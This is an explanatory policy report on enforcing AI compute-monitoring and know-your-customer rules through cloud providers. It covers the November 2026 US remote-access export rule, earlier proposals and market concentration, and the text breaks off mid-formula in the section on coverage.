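# Enforcing compute-monitoring rules through cloud providers: market concentration and switching costs

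## What a compute-monitoring rule asks of a cloud provider

A compute-monitoring rule is a legal duty on a company that supplies computing power for AI. Depending on the wording, the company must identify its customers, keep records of large-scale use, report that use, or refuse service. The purpose is to let a government see who is training the most powerful AI systems, and sometimes stop them, without relying only on what developers choose to disclose. This could work because training such a system takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and many developers rent them. The owner has a record of who pays for the chips and can switch them off.

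### Training runs and rented chips

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models. The total work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, and the capacity of a chip or set of chips is measured in operations per second. In a training run, a model processes a very large body of data while software repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights. Developers split this work across thousands of chips on a fast shared network and keep them busy for weeks or months. Running the finished model for users, called inference, also takes compute.

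The total for a run is a simple product, which *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) sets out as the basis for auditing cloud customers:

FLOP = peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a customer would need around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days at 34% utilisation to reach it. That chip count looks too high. An H100 has a rated peak of roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training, so 60,000 of them would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations under those conditions, and about 38,000 would be enough. A supplier would find it hard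 to overlook an order of either size.

Most developers cannot sensibly build their own computing infrastructure. The chips need land, power, cooling and network connections, developers would have to pay up front, and large operators run the equipment more cheaply. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) noted in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that by March 2024 almost all start-ups working on advanced AI had entered compute partnerships with large US technology companies. Chinese companies have another reason to rent, because US export controls bar them from buying the best American chips. Carnegie Endowment (2026) judges that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly by remote access to Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

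The usual arrangement is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which a provider keeps the hardware and rents out remote access to processing, storage and networking. The customer runs whatever software it likes on the machines. Buying access to somebody else's finished model is a different service, which Heim, Fist and colleagues exclude from their proposal.

Frontier developers, meaning those who build the most capable models of the day, get their compute from three kinds of source:

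- **Hyperscalers** are the few companies that run very large general-purpose clouds worldwide, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. AI chips are one product among many for them.
- **Specialist AI clouds** are smaller providers, such as CoreWeave and Lambda, that mainly rent out AI chips, often to a few large customers. The trade also calls them "neoclouds".
- **Self-supply** means that the developer or its parent company owns the chips, as when Google trains its Gemini models in its own data centres.

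Heim and colleagues count Apple and Meta as hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres, but the narrower sense, which covers only companies that rent out computing power, is more useful for a rule about customers. A company can also be both a cloud provider and an AI developer. Google, for example, rents computing power to Anthropic and trains competing models of its own.

When a developer supplies its own compute, no outside provider stands between it and the regulator. Heim and colleagues want the rule to apply anyway, so that a technology company cannot escape it by labelling its use as internal. This would produce records but no independent check, because the company would be reporting its own training run.

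### Securer, record keeper, verifier, enforcer

The idea, in the form policy debates now use, comes from two papers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require providers to check the identity of their largest AI customers. Egan and Heim credited Microsoft with an earlier, similar call. The later paper, *Governing Through the Cloud*, which they both co-wrote, broadened the proposal into a general account of compute providers as regulatory intermediaries, private companies that carry out part of a regulator's work. Airlines, for example, keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding when the law requires it.

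The 2024 paper gives providers four roles. The right-hand column gives its authors' own view of what was technically feasible at the time.

| Role | An act that belongs to it | Feasibility in 2024, according to Heim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protecting the servers that hold a model's weights from thieves | Good enough against opportunists, but not against well-resourced and persistent attackers |
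| Record keeper | Storing how many chips each customer used and for how long | High; providers already do it |
| Verifier | Checking a customer's claim that it trained several small models and not one large one | Likely for identity, amount of compute and broad type of work; impossible for details of code or data without access to them |
| Enforcer | Withholding chips until a developer proves that it has notified the government of a large run | High for closing an account; impossible for singling out one model without access to code or data |

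A law can impose some of these roles without the others. Record keeping mostly requires a provider to retain data it already collects. Verification requires it to examine those data, ask the customer questions and follow up when the answers do not fit. A provider might take enforcement action because of police intelligence rather than its own checks, and it could stop a single workload or reduce the customer's capacity during an investigation instead of closing the account. Heim and colleagues treat reporting to government as a separate role. In many cases they would have the provider keep its records to itself until an authority with legal powers asks for them, with automatic reports only for such things as very large training runs.

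Security is the easy role for a provider commercially, because customers want it and will pay for it. But keeping records for a regulator, checking a customer's statements and cutting off its access to chips can all put the provider in conflict with a customer that pays it a great deal of money.

### What the provider can see

Billing data are the most reliable evidence. A provider charges by type of chip, number of chips and hours, so it can work out how much compute a customer could have used, which Heim and colleagues call the theoretical compute budget. Customers can give false names and addresses, but they will find it very hard to alter the hours the provider records. A provider that also collects hardware readings, such as power draw, memory traffic or on-chip counters, can measure utilisation instead of assuming it.

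The result is an upper limit on the compute used for any single training run. The customer might have used all of it for one run, divided it among ten, or served a finished model to users. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model can take two to four times the compute of the training run, because of the experiments involved. So a customer whose total exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP may not have trained any single model above that level.

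A low total proves even less, because the customer may also be buying compute elsewhere. When a customer uses two or more providers at the same time, which is called multi-cloud, each provider's records cover only its own share. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) names this as the main weakness of billing data and metadata, which also miss any chips the customer keeps on its own premises. As a partial remedy, Heim and colleagues suggest that providers record the rate of use as well as the total. A customer that rents enough chips for a frontier training run and leaves after three weeks would then stand out by its rate, even if its total stayed under the threshold.

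Providers can also make a fair guess at the type of work a customer is running. In 2024 Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic among the chips and little traffic with the internet. Inference needs steady internet traffic because users are sending requests. In interviews, six commercial providers told them that providers often already collect this kind of data to tune their services.

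Some experimental evidence supports this. Researchers trained classifiers on the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which holds hardware readings from more than 3,000 workloads, and the classifiers distinguished AI workloads of ten model architectures with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues are rightly cautious about this result, because the researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves on a few types of hardware, and a 5% error rate may be far too high if each error results in a false report to a regulator. The people running the workloads weren't trying to hide anything, and according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, nobody has yet systematically tested how well such classifiers perform when a customer disguises its workloads. The 2024 description also fits pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, but reinforcement learning, in which a model generates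 many attempts and learns from their scores, probably looks much more like inference.

The provider does not see the customer's code or data, so it cannot tell what the customer means to do with the model, what went into the training, or whether the model passed or even underwent a safety test. Contracts normally forbid the provider to look, and some providers sell "confidential computing", which uses protected areas of the chip to make looking technically impossible. The same technology might one day let a customer prove a single fact, such as that it ran a particular safety test, without revealing anything else, but in 2024 this was still unproven in commercial use. A regulator can reasonably expect a provider to report roughly how much compute a customer used and whether it was probably for training, but would have to ask the developer whether the resulting model is dangerous.

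All this suits training better than inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that providers can also act as intermediaries for inference, but notes that they would then face huge numbers of small, often automated requests rather than the few long jobs for identifiable customers that training involves. It also cites the objection that capable open-weight models, which anyone can download, make control through the cloud partly obsolete because people can run them in so many places. This objection is strong against monitoring use but much weaker against a rule about frontier training, because the developer still needs a very large number of chips.

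### The know-your-customer proposal

Know-your-customer (KYC) duties come from banking law, which requires banks to establish who their clients are to guard against money laundering. Egan and Heim borrow most of these procedures for compute providers. A provider would collect the customer's company name, proof of incorporation, registered address, directors and tax number, and check them against government registers. It would then identify the beneficial owners, the people who actually control the company or hold at least 25% of it, because a shell company can have valid papers. The customer would describe in general terms what it wants the compute for, and if it meant to sublet the capacity, the provider would look into the intended users.

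A provider would keep checking customers after they signed a contract. It would watch for purchases that exceed what the stated project needs, or for chip usage that looks like training when the customer said it was deploying a model. It would also report customers that match a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Grounds could include unclear funding or an appearance on the Entity List, the US register of organisations under special export restrictions.

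Egan and Heim would apply the full procedure only above a set amount of compute, whereas banks identify everyone who opens an account. They suggested starting at the level of GPT-4 or Claude 2, which in 2023 would have covered a handful of models, and reviewing the threshold regularly. The provider would convert chip-hours into FLOP and set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim did not expect many borderline cases, since most customers use far less compute than a frontier developer, and orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team that already wants to know who is paying.

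One major argument for enforcing compute-monitoring rules through cloud providers is that they can end remote access to a chip at any time. Once a chip has left the country, by contrast, the government that licensed its export has little control over how it is used.

Stated purpose is the weakest part, and Egan and Heim concede that providers would struggle to verify it. The more common complaint is about privacy. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, for the view that cloud KYC is incompatible with other regulation, including privacy law. Heim and colleagues reply that frontier customers are companies, while laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protect individuals. This is mostly right for the usage data but less so for the ownership checks, because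 Egan and Heim's list includes beneficial owners' home addresses and dates of birth. At their threshold, though, that would affect few people.

Egan and Heim do not seem to have revised the scheme since, apart from including it in the 2024 paper. The gap it was meant to fill was still open in spring 2026, when *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, a commentary in Issues in Science and Technology, noted that US cloud providers had no binding obligation to verify their customers. Its example is Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government and used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon Web Services. The case came to light only because Reuters journalists went through Chinese procurement documents. A US export rule of November 2026 has since given exporters reason to collect records of foreign data centres' KYC checks, as National Law Review explains in *BIS Targets Remote Access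 to Advanced Computing* (2026).

### What has to be true for this to work

Both papers are mainly about what providers could do. Heim and colleagues mostly set aside whether the market would let this work. They expected their measures to have only a limited effect on competition, because so few companies would come under them, and left the detailed analysis to others. But market structure also affects how well the rule works. Enforcement through intermediaries works only if the regulated activity goes through them, customers cannot easily leave them, and they have reason to act against a customer when the rule requires it. These conditions can conflict. A developer that depends on one provider will find it hard to leave, but the provider may depend just as heavily on that developer's money.

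Whoever enforces such a rule therefore needs to know first which duties are in force and which companies they bind, and then how much frontier training runs on those companies' chips. They also need a way to add up one customer's use across several providers. Next, they need to judge whether customers would move elsewhere to avoid the rule, and whether a provider would report or suspend a customer whose business it depends on. The choice of competition-law tools depends on the answers, because a measure that makes it easier to change providers may also make it easier to avoid the rule.

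## Finding the duties in force and whom they bind

As of December 2026, a US export control is the only legal duty that puts much pressure on companies that rent out AI chips to check their customers. It applies to data centres outside the United States and to customers from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Neither EU law nor the frontier-AI laws of California and New York require a cloud provider to report that a customer is training a frontier model. A US proposal that would have required such reports for foreign customers has been stalled since January 2024.

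The table lists the main instruments. A restricted-country company is one whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another destination in Country Group D:5, the US government's list of arms-embargoed countries. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries on that list, including Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba.

| Instrument | Who must act | Trigger | Duty | Penalty | Position in December 2026 |
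|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US remote-access rule (November 2026) | Sellers of AI chips; operators of data centres outside the United States | Large-scale access for restricted-country companies | Check customers, get a licence | Export-control penalties; loss of future chips | In force |
| US chip-licensing rule (January 2026) | Exporters to China and Macau and, through them, the buyers | Application to ship certain AI chips | Screen remote users | Export-control penalties | In force |
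| US proposal for IaaS providers (January 2024) | US providers and their foreign resellers | Foreign customer opens an account or trains a large model | Identify the customer, report the training | Fines and prison under emergency-powers law | Apparently still a proposal |
| US AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | Exporters of AI chips | Export to almost anywhere | Get a licence or qualify for an exception | Export-control penalties | No longer law |
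| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models | Release in the EU; further duties from 10²⁵ FLOP | Document, notify, manage risks | Up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish safety plans, report incidents | Up to $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish safety plans, report incidents | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | Starts 1 January 2027 |

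The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows civil fines of about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

### What the November 2026 rule restricts

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) as an interim final rule, which takes effect at once while the agency collects comments. The rule adds section 744.24 to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rulebook for exports of sensitive goods. It has applied since 19 November 2026, and comments close on 19 January 2027.

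The licence requirement applies to hardware. A company needs a licence to ship advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, if it knows they are going to a data centre that provides or will provide more than a set amount of computing power to restricted-country companies. It also needs one to send the chips from one foreign country to another or to transfer them within a foreign country. BIS decides applications case by case. A foreign manufacturer can't avoid the requirement by building the chips into a larger product, because BIS does not apply the usual exemption for small amounts of US content.

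The data centre's operator may also need a licence. If it starts serving restricted-country companies above the threshold after the chips arrive, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), this applies even if the operator had no part in importing the chips, and operators headquartered in the US are not exempt. A hyperscaler's site in Singapore is therefore in the same position as a local company's.

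Section 744.24 does not cover a data centre in Virginia. As National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, a chip in a US data centre has not been exported, and the EAR define an in-country transfer as a change within a foreign country. The rule's preamble and notes also refer to foreign data centres. A Chinese company could therefore rent thousands of chips inside the United States without section 744.24 applying. This is a strange gap in a rule about remote access, although the US government has other ways to put pressure on a provider on its own soil.

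The rule would probably not have affected Shenzhen University's use of Amazon's cloud, because a university's order is likely to be far below the threshold, wherever the chips are.

BIS added a separate licence requirement for shipping the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that they will end up with prohibited users. This requirement depends only on the destination. Recipients with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports with product details. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals among preapproved companies. BIS can use the monthly reports to track how many chips American clouds are installing in those five countries, but not what customers do with them.

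### How much access counts, and whose

The threshold is "more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP". Total processing performance (TPP) is BIS's measure of a chip's capacity, and aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips. National Law Review describes TPP as twice the peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps times the bit length of the numbers. The rate is doubled because each step is a multiplication followed by an addition. National Law Review estimates that 758 H100 chips are enough to exceed the threshold, whereas a frontier training run uses tens of thousands.

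TPP measures capacity, so the length of the rental does not affect the calculation. On a plain reading, a data centre that rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company for a week is above the threshold, and one that rents the company 700 for a year is below it. It also does not matter whether the customer trains a model or runs one. BIS cites both activities as reasons for the rule, because it worries about military and intelligence uses such as cyber-espionage and weapons development.

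It is less clear whether an operator must add together the computing power it provides to all its restricted-country customers. Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s at one site. Each has access to about 7.9 million TPP, but together they have 15.8 million. WilmerHale describes the calculation as counting the access that "companies within the IFR's [interim final rule's] scope" receive at a data centre, which suggests one total for all of them. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) instead describes computing power provided to "an entity". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises the industry to comment on how the aggregation works, which suggests that the answer isn't obvious.

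Adding the customers together is probably the right reading, because the control applies to what the data centre provides and BIS refers to the companies the centre serves in the plural. An operator that counts each customer separately is taking a risk it could easily avoid by tracking the combined total.

Capacity at "linked data centers" also counts together. These are sites whose networks let them "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole", and a digital connection is enough. That seems to describe how a large cloud normally works, so a hyperscaler should expect BIS to treat many of its foreign sites as one. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the compute that serves restricted-country customers from the rest. This would make the counting easier and let an inspector see much more clearly who is using what. Capacity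 at the sites of unconnected operators is not added together, so a customer could split its orders among them.

### Customers of customers

A Chinese company could try to hide its use of the chips by having someone else rent them. According to Holland & Knight, the preamble to the BIS rule extends the licence requirement to a data centre that serves an unrestricted customer. The requirement applies if the exporter has reason to know that the customer is training AI models for a restricted-country company, helping to train them, or providing models to such a company.

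Providing models is by far the broadest of these. A Singaporean start-up might train a model on rented chips in Malaysia and sell access to a bank in Shanghai. Even if the start-up has no Chinese owners and trained nothing on the bank's behalf, under the preamble's wording the data centre may now be providing compute "for" a Chinese company. It is unclear how much of the start-up's compute would then count towards the 12 million. Counting all of it would be harsh, since the bank might account for a tiny part of the start-up's business, but the operator has no obvious way to measure the bank's share because it sees the start-up's chips and hours, not its sales.

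It is also difficult to tell which customers are covered because of who owns them. The trigger in section 744.24 refers to headquarters and ultimate parents. But under a note to the section, exporters are to find out whether a data centre's customers are under "direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the restricted countries, and Holland & Knight reads this as widening "ultimate parent" to include control. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) also describes customers that restricted-country persons own or control as covered. BIS says it wants to stop companies from escaping the rule through spin-offs and restructurings. However, the rule apparently sets no ownership percentage, whereas Egan and Heim's proposal used 25%.

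### What the seller and the operator must find out

The licence requirement depends on "knowledge", which in export law includes awareness of a high probability. Normally this gives companies a reason not to ask too many questions. BIS has reversed the incentive with Note 3 to the new section:

1. To show that it lacked knowledge, a seller of chips must obtain information from the foreign data centre about the centre's own know-your-customer checks, and be able to hand it to BIS.
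2. Those checks must cover the ownership and control of the data centre's customers.
3. If the data centre refuses or is unable to supply enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use. The seller must resolve the doubt before it ships.

The duty therefore reaches operators through their suppliers. BIS may have little direct power over a small operator in Johor, but it has power over the companies that sell the operator its servers, and the operator needs those companies to grow. No company can safely sell chips to an operator that keeps no customer records.

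Sellers that ship without a licence because none is needed must also tell the recipient that a later change to restricted use will require BIS's permission. National Law Review adds that they must tell the recipient to follow the EAR's know-your-customer guidance. Legal 500 reads the rule as imposing a continuing duty to monitor, so a company that later learns of a change in use may have to notify BIS. BIS can also notify a particular company in writing that it needs a licence for specified items. This may be the rule's most practical power for an enforcer, because it removes any argument about what the company knew.

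Of the four roles that Heim and colleagues gave to providers, operators now act as verifiers, who check identity and ownership, and as enforcers, who must turn a customer away or get a licence. They are record keepers only as far as they need to prove that they did this properly. The rule does not require them to report regularly to the government on how much compute each customer used, so BIS will mostly see the records when it asks for them or when a chip seller becomes concerned.

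### Existing services and the recommender exception

Some data centres were already providing large amounts of compute to restricted-country companies when the rule appeared. BIS gives them until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions".

That threat is oddly vague for a legal duty. The chips are already in place and the customer is the same, so there is no new event that BIS could call a transfer. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't specify which prohibition these licences would lift, or define the "significant" amount of computing power that makes a licence necessary, though BIS seems to mean the 12 million threshold. An operator that ignores the deadline might have broken no identifiable rule on 18 February, but it could still have trouble buying its next generation of chips. That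 would probably be worse than a fine for most operators, though one about to leave the business has much less to fear from it.

There is one notable exception to the licence requirement, for "commercial recommender systems", the software with which online shops and social media companies choose what to show each user. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. Three conditions apply:

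- The system must exist exclusively to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content.
- It must not generate new content.
- Someone must report the arrangement to BIS.

The word "exclusively" makes the exception hard to apply. A large social media company may well train recommender systems and language models on the same type of chip, with the same engineers. The operator may be able to tell that the customer is training a model, but it will struggle to tell which kind without seeing the code or data. An operator that uses the exception will therefore depend heavily on the customer's word, perhaps with a contract that lets it inspect. It would help if BIS asked in its report form how the operator checked the customer's claim.

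### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS used to tell companies that renting out computation was not an export. According to Legal 500, it took this position in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014. BIS reasoned that a provider of computing capacity sends the user no goods, software or technology, so the service "would not be subject to the EAR", in the wording WilmerHale quotes.

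The new rule tries to avoid this problem by regulating the chips. Export law plainly covers the shipment of a chip to Malaysia, and BIS has long made licences depend on what the recipient will do with the goods, so its authority over new shipments looks fairly solid. That authority looks weaker when an operator that already owns its chips signs up a Chinese customer, because no hardware changes hands and BIS has to describe a change of customer as a transfer. The legal basis for the 90-day provision is weaker still, because in that case the customer hasn't changed either.

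Critics can also cite the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the export-control statute to remote access through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but it has not become law, and it will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027. BIS had argued for the bill. WilmerHale infers that the agency thought it needed a change in the statute, and a company fighting a penalty would certainly argue the same. This weakens BIS's position but does not defeat it, because agencies often ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they already have.

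The most contentious part of the preamble concerns past exports. Since October 2023, section 744.23(a)(3) has required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a restricted country. BIS now claims that these words always covered more than direct deliveries. In its view, they apply if such an entity bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or was the exclusive or primary remote user of the data centre, with more than 50% of total compute. BIS advises companies that broke the rule on this reading to submit a "voluntary self disclosure".

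The 50% test is based on share rather than size. A site with 500 H100s is below the new threshold even if it rents all of them to one Chinese company. However, on BIS's reading of the older control, the site's supplier might have needed a licence anyway.

Few lawyers seem to have read the 2023 wording this way at the time. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) described one of that year's licence requirements, for chips "to or for any company" from the restricted countries, as a way to stop those companies from obtaining chips through their foreign subsidiaries and branches. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) treats it as fact that companies from these countries have been able to rent such chips abroad. National Law Review calls the new interpretation retroactive, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions "contestable".

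BIS has a reasonable case on purchasers. If a Chinese company pays for chips and has them delivered to a Malaysian operator, it is natural to say that the exporter supplied them for the Chinese company. The words "for an entity" support the 50% test much less well, and a company that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions would have a good argument that it had no fair warning.

A court may not settle this soon. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's work from most of the usual rules on judicial review of agencies, so a challenge is most likely to come from a company that BIS has tried to penalise. For an enforcer, the safest first case would be against a seller that asked a foreign data centre about its customer checks, got no proper answer and still shipped the chips after 19 November 2026. Cases about rentals from 2024 are more useful for obtaining disclosures than for winning in court.

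There is also some doubt about how keen the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will be to enforce the rule. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies don't usually say that others wrote their rules, and WilmerHale reads the description as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue this one.

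### Earlier attempts

The January 2024 proposal for IaaS providers came closest to the know-your-customer scheme that Egan and Heim proposed. It rested on two executive orders. The first, from January 2021, told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US providers to verify their foreign customers' identities. The second, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, told the department to propose that providers also report foreign customers who train large models.

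According to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*, the proposal would require US providers and their foreign resellers to set up a "Customer Identification Program", keep records, and tell the government when a foreign person used their services to train a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The identity checks would apply to foreign account holders of any size and from any country, and to data centres inside the United States, which the November 2026 rule leaves out.

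The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* was still a proposal in March 2025, when AGORA, a public database of AI laws, last copied the text. The commentary in Issues in Science and Technology found no binding duty on US cloud providers to verify their customers in spring 2026, and none of the law firms' accounts of the November rule describes one either. It seems safe to treat the proposal as dormant. President Trump revoked the 2023 order that called for the training reports but not the 2021 order that called for the identity checks, so the checks would be easier to revive than the reports.

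The 2023 order also directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies on large training runs and large computing clusters in the United States. In September 2024, BIS proposed making these reports quarterly, but the order was revoked before BIS issued a final rule. The proposed rule was the closest the federal government has come to imposing a standing duty to report domestic frontier training, and it would have bound developers and cluster owners directly.

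The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 instead imposed a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists its main exceptions. Companies in the United States and 18 allied countries could receive chips without a licence, and anybody outside the embargoed countries could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year. Large cloud companies could apply for a general authorisation to build data centres around the world. Authorised companies had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries, and meet reporting and other requirements. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinds it.

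Some of its conditions survive but are harder to find. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was imposing many of the same know-your-customer requirements through agreements with individual countries and case-by-case conditions. Anyone checking what a data centre must do should therefore ask to see its export licences and any government agreement behind the project, as well as reading the regulations.

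The January 2026 rule on selling chips to China itself also includes a know-your-customer condition. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), replaced a presumption that BIS would refuse licences for certain chips with case-by-case review. The Federal Register text requires, among other conditions, that the company receiving the chips use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The US government is therefore relying on data centres in China to keep out users it has blacklisted. If this fails, BIS can punish the exporter and refuse the next licence, but it's hard to see how BIS would find out.

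### Duties on model developers

In the EU AI Act, a "provider" is the company that develops a model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The Act's many duties on providers therefore don't apply to a cloud company that only rents out chips. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that includes the compute used for training. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to carry systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or learning that it will.

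California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also bind developers, and put the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish how they manage severe risks and report serious safety incidents. Google and Microsoft have duties under such laws if they train large enough models, but not when they only rent out the computing power that another developer uses for training.

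California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have imposed duties on cloud companies, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer that bought enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, assess whether the customer intended to train one, and be able to shut down the customer's resources promptly. These duties would have applied to both foreign and domestic customers. The same senator's bill a year later, SB 53, left out the duties on cloud companies.

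Regulators in the EU and California thus depend on what developers declare. They can ask how much compute a training run used, and the developer's cloud bills would be good evidence, but these laws don't require cloud companies to routinely report their own figures for comparison.

### Who the customer is, and what it is training

The duties now in force serve a different purpose from those a safety regulator would want. An export control requires the provider to find out who the customer is and where its parent company is based, while a safety rule would require it to find out which customers, including domestic ones, are training models above some level of capability or compute.

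The two tests pick out very different customers. Section 744.24 does not apply to an American company that rents 100,000 chips in Texas to train the most capable model in the world. But if a Chinese logistics company rents 800 H100s in Thailand to plan delivery routes, the data centre may need a licence. Both results fit the aim of export control, which is to keep computing power from particular countries, but they have little to do with whether a model is dangerous.

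The distinction is imperfect, because the recommender exception and the extension to customers who train models for somebody else both depend on what the customer uses the chips for. But operators only have to ask how a customer uses the chips when a restricted-country company is involved, so they don't have to ask this of a customer whose owners and clients are all American.

The provider's duties after the check also differ. A provider that finds a restricted-country company above the threshold must stop or get a licence. A safety rule would usually let the training go ahead while the provider kept records or notified the government, with suspension only for developers that broke the rules. Providers will probably find it easier to turn away a Chinese customer they were not supposed to serve than to report on their largest American customer.

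Still, much of the work overlaps. An operator that follows the November rule will have checked who owns its customers, counted the capacity that some of them use across linked sites, and asked whom they are working for. Extending those records to every large customer would not be technically difficult, but it would need a different legal basis, because export law depends on something leaving the country and the emergency-powers law behind the 2024 proposal depends on a foreign interest. Congress or a state legislature would probably have to create the duty for purely domestic training.

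## Measuring how much frontier training the rule reaches

At the end of 2025, the five largest US developers rented about half of the computing power they used for AI. A rule that applied to every cloud provider, but only to its customers' use of chips, would therefore reach roughly half of these developers' AI work. The current export controls reach almost none of it, because the two big renters, OpenAI and Anthropic, are American.

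An enforcer needs to know the rule's coverage, which is the share of frontier training compute held by companies the rule binds. Cloud market shares, which analysts publish every quarter, are a poor guide to coverage.

### Cloud market shares and the concentration index

Competition authorities sum up market shares in a single number, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, it is the sum of the squares of the shares:

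HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ to sₙ are the companies' shares in percent. Squaring gives large companies more weight, so one company with 40% of the market adds 1,600 points, while forty companies with 1% each add 40 in total. A monopoly scores 10,000. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, US agencies generally treat a market between 1,000 and 1,800 points as moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

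The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished a long investigation of cloud services in July 2025. In the CMA's *Summary of final decision*, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) each have 30 to 40% of the UK market for infrastructure as a service in 2024. Euronews (2025) gives Google's share as 5 to 10%. Because these are ranges, the index can only be rough:

| | AWS | Microsoft | Google | Sum of squares |
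|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low end | 30% | 30% | 5% | 1,825 |
| Midpoint | 35% | 35% | 7.5% | about 2,500 |
| High end | 40% | 40% | 10% | 3,300 |

Smaller providers share 35% of the market at the low end, and if none is bigger than Google, they can add at most 175 points. So the UK market is highly concentrated whichever figures are used.

*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) lists worldwide shares for the third quarter of 2026 from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm: AWS 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, Oracle and Alibaba 4% each, SpaceX 3%, and Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce 2% each. Twelve more companies have about 1% each. The squared shares add up to about 1,360, which indicates an only moderately concentrated market. Synergy's figures are global and include platform services and hosted private clouds, so they describe a different market from the CMA's. The choice of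 market matters a great deal in a competition case, but neither index measures how much frontier training the rule covers.

One reason is that most of these sales have nothing to do with training. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reports Synergy's estimate that AI-specific services make up around a third of the total, and that third includes running models as well as training them. Another is that the figures leave out companies that use their own chips. Meta has no cloud business, so its share is zero, although it owned about 10% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI appear in Synergy's ranking because they sell access to their models, although they own very few of the chips they use. Oracle owns the second-largest AI data centre in the world by computing capacity, but its share is 4%.

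The index can also change a lot while coverage stays the same. If AWS and Microsoft merged their clouds, the worldwide index would rise by 988 points (2 × 26 × 19), but a rule that already bound both companies would cover as much training as before.

### Calculating coverage

For a rule that applies only to companies renting out compute, two numbers are enough:

coverage = r × b

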